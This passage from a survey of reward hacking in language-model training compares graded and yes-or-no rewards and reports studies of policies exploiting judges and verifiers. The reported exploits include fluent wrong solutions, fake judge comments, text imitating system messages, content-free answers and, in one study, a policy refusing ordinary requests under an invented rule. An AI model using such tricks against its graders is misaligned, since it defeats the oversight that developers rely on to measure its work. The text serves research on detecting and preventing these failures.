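Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. In biographies, the larger model made an average of 30.0 claims before yes-or-no training and 13.6 afterward, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. It dropped unsupported claims without adding correct ones, which is probably what a reader of biographies would want.

On short-answer questions, the yes-or-no reward accepts "I don't know". After training with it, the larger model declined to answer 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame, and 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. On PopQA, the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Because it attempted fewer questions, its correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to about 18%, but it also gave far fewer wrong answers. The gap between the two rewards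 on short answers is weak evidence about the effect of the number of reward levels, since the contradiction check accepts an abstention by design and the share of supported claims is undefined when there are no claims.

This reward is also open to abuse through abstention, since a policy that replied "I don't know" to every prompt would earn the maximum each time. The KL penalty counters this by keeping the policy near the starting model. With the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the coefficient to 0.003 kept its answers informative. Chen and colleagues don't name the model in their account of these runs. The run with the weaker penalty contradicts the lay summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which claims that models can't cheat this reward with vaguer or shorter answers.

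### The same verifier, asked for a rating

In the most relevant ablation, Chen and colleagues kept the retrieval and the verifier but asked the verifier for a number from 0 to 10. The policy then exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles of response, as the argument about smooth feedback predicts. The instructions for the two rewards suggest how this could happen.

The rating is the verifier's confidence that the response contains no error, where 8 to 10 means very confident and 5 means unsure. If a plain response gets a 7 and a more polished version with the same facts gets a 9, training on the rating reinforces the polish. Under the yes-or-no instruction, the verifier would probably accept both, so they would get the same reward.

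Chen and colleagues, however, used a different question for the yes-or-no test instead of rounding the ratings. Under the yes-or-no instruction, the verifier should reject a response only for a clear contradiction, so a claim that the passages don't cover doesn't lead to rejection. On the rating scale, an ambiguous case belongs near the middle, so the policy could score higher by making uncheckable claims sound more certain. Some of the difference between the two runs may therefore come from how the verifier handles missing evidence.

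They did round VeriScore to a yes-or-no reward, using a threshold of 0.5. This comparison is cleaner, and its result goes the other way, since the rounded reward was still sensitive to style and the policy's usefulness still declined. The invented response above shows one way this can happen, because adding five irrelevant claims changes its result from rejection to acceptance. Rounding removes the small rewards for each added claim, but a policy that already varies how much it writes will sometimes cross the threshold by chance.

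Scoring responses by the share of claims not contradicted made VeriScore handle missing evidence more like the yes-or-no check. This reward still had many levels, and the policy exploited it by making true statements that were less relevant to the question.

### Partial credit and the whole response

Chen and colleagues conclude that their reward works because it judges the response as a whole and is yes-or-no. Their ablations fit this conclusion. A rating of the whole response failed, and so did a yes-or-no reward built from a count of claims, which suggests that neither property is enough on its own.

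VeriScore lets true claims offset false ones, much as a plain sum of step scores lets harmless steps offset a wrong one. Judging the whole response matters because it prevents this. A check that rejects any contradiction gives no credit for extra claims, and each one puts the reward at risk. This kind of check therefore fails by encouraging brevity, while VeriScore can also fail by encouraging padding.

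The absence of partial credit has an effect that the five premises leave out. They concern the ranking of failures, but a yes-or-no reward also removes the ranking of successes. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a yes-or-no reward, the exponential is the same for every accepted response, so accepted responses keep the proportions they had before training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a theoretical result of this kind, that the method makes responses with errors rarer and preserves the distribution of error-free ones. With a graded reward, small differences can be decisive. At $\beta = 0.003$, raising a response's reward from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies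 its probability by $e^{33}$, or more than $10^{14}$, relative to a response that stays at 0.8. If a generic sentence accounts for that extra 0.1, the ideal policy will nearly always include it.

A plausible reason AlpacaEval scores held up is that the yes-or-no reward gives the model no reason to change the tone, structure or level of detail of answers that pass. This includes answers with errors the verifier missed.

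It also doesn't preserve the overall mix of long and short responses. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence. A response with 30 claims then passes 21% of the time, and one with five claims passes 77% of the time. If one response in ten had five claims before training and the rest had 30, the short ones would make up about 29% of those accepted. A policy can therefore become briefer by producing more of what already passes, without finding a new exploit.

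The formula does not explain why one run collapsed into very short answers. At both coefficients, 0.001 and 0.003, the ideal policy would almost never write a rejected response, and it would write accepted responses in the same proportions. The difference between the runs must come from how training moved the policy, which the formula doesn't describe.

### What a ceiling can and cannot do

Under a yes-or-no reward, an exploit can't earn more than an honest success does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show why a limit of this kind can matter. They write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the judge's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

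$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

Extreme errors are then rare, but still common enough for a policy to exploit. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying close to zero KL divergence from the starting policy and gaining no true value. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous error.

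If a judge gives an output a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. Raising their frequency to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that instead earns rewards above a million on one in 100,000 outputs gains at least as much, at a divergence of about 0.00015. A KL penalty can't stop this, because the divergence needed for the same gain keeps shrinking as the judge's errors grow. If no output can earn more than 1, however, an exploit on 1% of outputs adds at most 0.01 to the average.

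Kwa and colleagues therefore list a bounded reward as one way to prevent this failure, but the limit has to apply to each output. Under heavy-tailed errors, limiting only the average reward makes things worse, because the policy can reach the limit with a few extreme outputs and keep the KL penalty low by changing nothing else. They also warn that a limit can distort the task. For example, clipped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

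This argument probably doesn't describe ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that scores from two public reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best example on 1% of outputs would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by less than 0.03. They prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Since over-optimization happens anyway, they suspect that errors and true value are not independent in practice.

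The argument explains even less about the factuality experiments, where every factuality reward already had a ceiling. VeriScore's supported share can't exceed 1, and the rating stopped at 10. The rewards differed in how many decent responses got the maximum score. If an accurate answer gets the full yes-or-no reward, padding or polish can't raise it further. The same answer might get 0.7 from VeriScore because the search missed some evidence, and the policy can still gain the other 0.3 by less honest means.

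Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ceilings on graded scores. They trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. Lowering the maximum reward reduced hacking. Their preferred method compares the reward model's score $r$ for a response with its score $r_{\text{ref}}$ for a reference response:

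$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It changes fastest when the two scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training, and levels off as the policy's score rises above the other. An advantage of 1 gives 0.73, an advantage of 4 gives 0.98, and increasing the advantage to 8 adds almost nothing. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model to the starting one on AlpacaEval, after correcting for length.

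| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Comparison with a reference, as above | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Both successful rewards are graded, and they came from the same reward model as the unchanged score. This is strong evidence that a reward with many levels need not lead to collapse. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the average score, so the upper limit rises as the policy learns to inflate its scores.

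Fu and colleagues trace much of the benefit to the critic, which has trouble learning when rewards become very large. They report that the benefit is smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, and that Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with or without the ceiling. Their method mainly keeps the model good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. It does little to improve the best version of the model.

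GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may weaken a soft ceiling further because it can magnify the small differences that remain near the top of the curve. Under a yes-or-no reward, this can't separate accepted responses from one another because they all receive the same reward.

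## Graded scores from weaker and stronger language-model judges

A language-model judge that answers yes or no assigns a probability to each, and a developer can use the probability of "yes" as the reward. This reward can't exceed 1, but unlike a yes-or-no verdict, it ranks the responses the judge accepts. Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) used it to train small models against eight judges of differing accuracy. The form of the reward was the same for every judge, so the study shows how much exploitation depends on the judge.

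### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang's two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B) and worked on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. Let $G$ be the judge's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". The reward was

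$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aG + b)}}.$$

Wang fitted $a$ and $b$ for each judge on answers the policies gave before reinforcement learning, so that answers with a reward of 0.8 were right roughly 80% of the time. Training on this reward should improve a policy as long as its answers resemble those used in the fit. But training changes the answers, and the reward may not be accurate for the new ones.

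To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each pair at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked the false-positive rate at that threshold. If the rate starts at $F_0$ and reaches $F$, the fooled share is $(F - F_0)/(1 - F_0)$, the fraction of the distance from $F_0$ to 1 that the rate has covered. In the table, AUC is the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The fooled share covers training steps 101 to 150.

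| Judge | Policy | AUC | Policy accuracy, start → step 150 | Share of answers accepted | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.83 |
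| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.47 | – | 0.98 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.97 |

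No pair gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy across repeated runs at any point. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. With the 3B Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while their accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

Wang repeated the recipe with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their scores rather than the recipe. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may reflect the short training rather than the judge. Short training doesn't explain its collapse under the weakest judges, because its accuracy stayed near 0.32 with the true reward.

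In the training log, the accuracy of sampled answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs, including from 0.51 to 0.74 for the 1.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge. But accuracy hardly improved on the held-out tests, where the policy chose its most probable word at every step. In the four pairs that Wang examined, most of the rise in sampled accuracy came from random samples becoming more like the answer the policy already favored. Rewarding true correctness had the same effect early in training.

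### What the judges accepted

Most of the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, written fluently. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang and an AI agent read, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In one case, the larger policy correctly calculated that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge gave this answer a reward of 0.82. Length did not explain why wrong answers were accepted. Those that the 3B Qwen judge accepted averaged 124 tokens, and the others averaged 146.

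The policies made such mistakes before training too, and at the chosen thresholds the judges already accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers, so the policies had to change little to reach the blind spot. There is one hint of a policy following a judge's smaller preferences. With the 3B Llama judge, policies often replaced the final line's required format with wording common in Llama models, while every run with the 3B Qwen judge kept the required format.

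### How much the judge matters

Training exploited more accurate judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled share was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. In each family with judges of several sizes, the larger judge did better. For the smaller policy, the fooled share fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.37 as the Qwen2.5 judge grew. But the fooled share also varied among judges of similar size. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

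A competing explanation is that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability lags behind the policy's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang compared policy-judge pairs chosen to separate this explanation from one based on the judge's own accuracy. The 0.5B policy was further behind its 3B judge than the 1.5B policy was behind its 7B judge, yet it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. This result favors the accuracy explanation, but Wang concludes that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

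Each pair had only two to four runs, and the correlation treats the pairs as independent although they share judges and policies. Wang fixed many of the other comparisons in advance but added the correlation after seeing the results. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking the figures and reading the sampled answers.

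### The comparison with a yes-or-no reward

Wang did not train any policy on yes-or-no verdicts from the same judges. The reward for true correctness had only two values, but it also came from a nearly perfect judge instead of a fallible one, so comparing it with the graded scores can't isolate the effect of using two values.

Rounding the scores at Wang's thresholds would still have left many judge errors to exploit. Early in training, about 22% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were right. The 1.5B Qwen judge accepted 80% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so about two thirds of the answers it accepted would have been wrong. The 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers, so about 40% of the answers it accepted would have been wrong. Exploitation might still have been slower without the ranking within each category.

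Asking the judge for one random verdict per answer would change even less. Suppose the judge says yes to output $y$ with probability $q(y)$, and the reward $v$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average of $v$ for a given output is $q(y)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[q(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Rewarding a model with the judge's yes-or-no verdicts gives the same policy gradient, on average, as rewarding it with the judge's probability of saying yes, but with more noise. This is only approximately true if the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO. A yes-or-no reward therefore removes the ranking among failures only if the judge nearly always gives the same verdict on the same output. If a judge accepts one bad answer 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, the second still gets a higher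 reward on average.

### When a smoother reward is safer

"Smooth" can also describe how much the reward changes between similar outputs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of smoothness can protect against exploitation. Suppose a judge rates a wrong solution 2 out of 5, but rates it 5 once it contains stray brackets. The brackets don't improve the mathematics, so the jump must be an error. Exploits of this kind lose their high score when the output changes slightly, whereas a correct solution should keep its 5 when the wording changes a little.

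The formal version assumes that the true reward $R^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between outputs. Two outputs at most $\delta$ apart then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the judge's scores for them differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the judge has the difference wrong. Let $P$ be the share of output pairs for which this happens, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Ackermann and colleagues measure the judge's error by how much worse it predicts preferences between pairs of outputs than the true reward would, and they prove that this error is at least

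$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

A policy whose outputs avoid sharp jumps lowers this minimum, although the judge may still be wrong in other ways. To steer the policy toward flatter regions, Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average reward $J$:

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \big\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \big\rVert^2.$$

The penalty grows with how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. The program computes the ordinary policy gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same outputs. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. This requires no derivative of the judge. In the paper's experiments on a harder set of mathematics problems, computing the correction added about 90 milliseconds to an update, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating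 the answers.

They tested the method on GSM8K with a 1.5B Qwen judge that rated correctness from 1 to 5. This judge also saw the correct answer, so its task was easier than that of Wang's judges. Without the penalty, the policies still learned to raise their ratings with odd formatting, such as excess brackets and invented markup. The table gives test accuracy in percent for these runs and for runs in which a program checked the answers.

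| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't have caused the larger model's fall to 1.9%. With the same judge and the same five levels, changing the update brought accuracy to 67.8%. The gradient also grew as exploitation began, which a developer could watch for without knowing the true answers. But the results for the larger model come from single runs, and they did not tune the KL penalty for this task, so the penalty's disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. The 3% starting score suggests that the test is strict about format, in which case the 1.9% result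 may partly reflect answers the checking program couldn't read.

Judge quality still mattered. Both policies did worse when trained with the judge and the gradient penalty than when trained with the program and no penalty. In another comparison, a policy trained with the penalty on the 1.5B judge's ratings did about as well as one trained without the penalty on a 4B judge's ratings.

Flatness depends little on the number of levels in a reward. A yes-or-no reward is flat where every rewording of an answer gets the same verdict, but rounding scores to yes or no can also make a reward sharper. If a judge gives two nearly identical answers 0.49 and 0.51, rounding at 0.5 turns a difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1, the largest possible.

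Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers continuous outputs, while text consists of discrete tokens, and in mathematics one digit can separate a correct answer from a wrong one. They also acknowledge that the penalty could favor a region that is flat but wrong, though they did not see this happen. The fluent mistakes in Wang's study may form such regions, because a reworded solution with the same wrong sum would probably still pass.

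### Judges that reason before they score

More computation might make a judge harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that score a response immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first. They had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, act as the gold judge and rate responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7B to 14B parameters, to predict these ratings. The reasoning judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

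Liu and colleagues then trained three policies on the smaller judges' ratings for up to 1,200 steps. They made the reward finer than the ten-point scale by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gave 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward was 7.4.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned a perfect 9 from the training judge while the gold judge's ratings fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it, nor did a KL penalty. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold judge's ratings kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster.

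The late rise came from the policy exploiting the gold judge. Liu and colleagues read outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule against them, and add a favorable assessment of its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples. The gold judge still gave high ratings after its instructions were rewritten to target the behavior.

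The same policy did well on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, although the judge there was GPT-4.1, which compared responses in pairs. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, and 39.1% on difficult prompts. The other two policies scored lower. A developer who relied on the gold judge and this benchmark would have seen encouraging results on both, even though the policy refused to do its task.

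Agreement between the training judge and the gold judge did not predict the outcome. The table shows their agreement before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | high |
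| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | high |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | low |

A plausible explanation is that judges that learned from the gold judge's reasoning also acquired its weaknesses, so policies that learned to exploit them could also exploit the gold judge. Judges without that training had different weaknesses, so the gold judge could detect the exploits. If so, the high ratings in the table are not evidence of better oversight. They also complicate the link between accuracy and exploitation in Wang's study, because agreement on ordinary responses is weak evidence about the unusual responses that a policy produces after a thousand steps.

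Liu and colleagues also tried judges that only pick the better of two responses. A response's reward was its share of wins within its group, as in the pairwise remedy for image generators. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge again did badly with the gold judge. The policy trained with a reasoning judge won high ratings, again through adversarial outputs, and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning judges raises a gold judge's ratings more, but warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark. They suggest combining several judges and updating them as new exploits appear.

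### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave the judge help during training instead of improving the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

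The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of yes votes. Averaging eight of the random yes-or-no verdicts described above reduces the noise. Training did not require the true answers, so Kenton and colleagues could reserve them for measuring exploitation.

In the single-policy runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers also fell steadily. The policy learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

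In debate training, the same model also plays a critic that reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. If six of eight votes favor the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. After training, only the solver's first answer matters. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the single policy, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

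Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training can't easily explain all of the stability, since early versions of debate with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than the single policy.

The benefit was larger for a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the single policy exploited it faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, making accuracy almost as high as in debate with the normal judge. However, the critic often fabricated quotations and errors that the weak judge believed.

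Asking the judge which of two solutions was better, without a critic, led to faster exploitation than having it score one at a time. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Comparing outputs directly can reduce noise, as Christiano suggested, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently prefers the wrong features.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy trained on a language model's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. They hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If they are right, a better judge only delays exploitation. Liu and colleagues' results with larger non-reasoning judges fit this prediction, but Wang's runs, at 150 to 250 steps,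 are too short to test it.

Debate also gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in early experiments with no limit on the critic's visible reply, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The critic still used bold type, capitals and demands for a particular verdict, and it learned to attack solutions even when instructed to confirm correct ones. Kenton and colleagues warn that the word limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. They tested debate only on mathematics, where a final answer is right or wrong, and expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjective tasks.

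## Mathematics verifiers that answer only yes or no

Developers who train models on mathematics often use a verifier, a judge that compares a solution with a known correct answer and returns only yes or no. This is an easier task than the one given to Wang's judges and the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, which had to assess solutions without seeing the correct answer. A verifier also gives the policy no partial credit to learn from. Policies have still learned to exploit verifiers, sometimes with answers that contain no mathematics.

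### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collapse of a training run revealed this weakness. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The verifier, a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters, consistently accepted these phrases as correct.

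They then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six short opening phrases in four languages. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks and two general reasoning benchmarks. The judges saw each question and its correct answer, and the general-purpose models had instructions to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives several judges' average false-positive rates across all responses and benchmarks, and each judge's highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

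| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 added examples (Master-RM) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

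A developer could easily miss this weakness because the judges did well on ordinary solutions. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Within the Qwen2.5 family, false positives were low at 7 to 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so larger models were not consistently safer.

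Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes did not reliably help. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting reduces random errors, and these errors are consistent. Hiding the question worked much better on mathematics, where the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees a question beside its correct answer sometimes checks whether those two match and overlooks the response. On one general reasoning benchmark, however, hiding the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question there.

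To repair the verifier, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set and had a language model write step-by-step solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labeled it incorrect. They then trained Master-RM on these examples and the original 160,000. None of the added sentences matched the ten test responses, so the model had learned more than which specific phrases to reject. Master-RM also agreed with human graders about as well as before. Most of the improvement over the base model came from the original examples, which had already reduced the average rate to 1.1%, while the added examples mainly fixed the worst cases.

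These rates come from fixed responses, and a policy in training could find others. Zhao and colleagues found more by searching for phrases similar to the ones they had tested. AdvJudge-Zero, an automated method, searches for short sequences that change a judge's verdict from no to yes.

### Which exploit a policy finds first

Policies don't always exploit a verifier's known weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) cites a puzzling case from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. One verifier accepted many content-free answers in tests, but policies did not exploit it in training. They did exploit a more accurate verifier that Huang and colleagues had made by training the first one further.

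Lyu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call exposure. A policy can learn an exploit only if it produces the exploit and the judge accepts it. If a training step uses $N$ responses, the policy produces a pattern in a share $\hat p$ of them, and the judge accepts the pattern at a rate $f$, then

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\, f.$$

This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3 rewards per step, or about 300 in 100 steps. A pattern that always passes but appears in only 0.01% of responses would need over 11,000 steps to earn as many, if the policy kept producing it at the same rate.

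To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They chose 14 kinds of exploit, including stray symbols, random characters, opening phrases, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and text that imitates a system message. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind of exploit on 471 problems. A separate program checked the answers during training, but its results were not part of the reward.

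The starting model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about 0.01%, so Lyu and colleagues added them at known rates. They first trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some with exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the rates rotated across three versions so that every pattern appeared once at each rate. This separated how often the model produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

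They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and the three starting policies. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and the last three used policies with no added exploits. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

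Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and was the most frequently produced in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. Across the 12 runs, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 3 took hold after about 90 steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. The result also explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The more accurate verifier accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original model it came from accepted them on 13% and 37%. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, policies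 exploited the more accurate verifier from all three starting points but exploited the original from only one.

The added exploits made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would expect in ordinary data. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six further tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They picked pairs in which the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

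| Judge and pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by judge | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B: lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: opening phrase | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: unsupported claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
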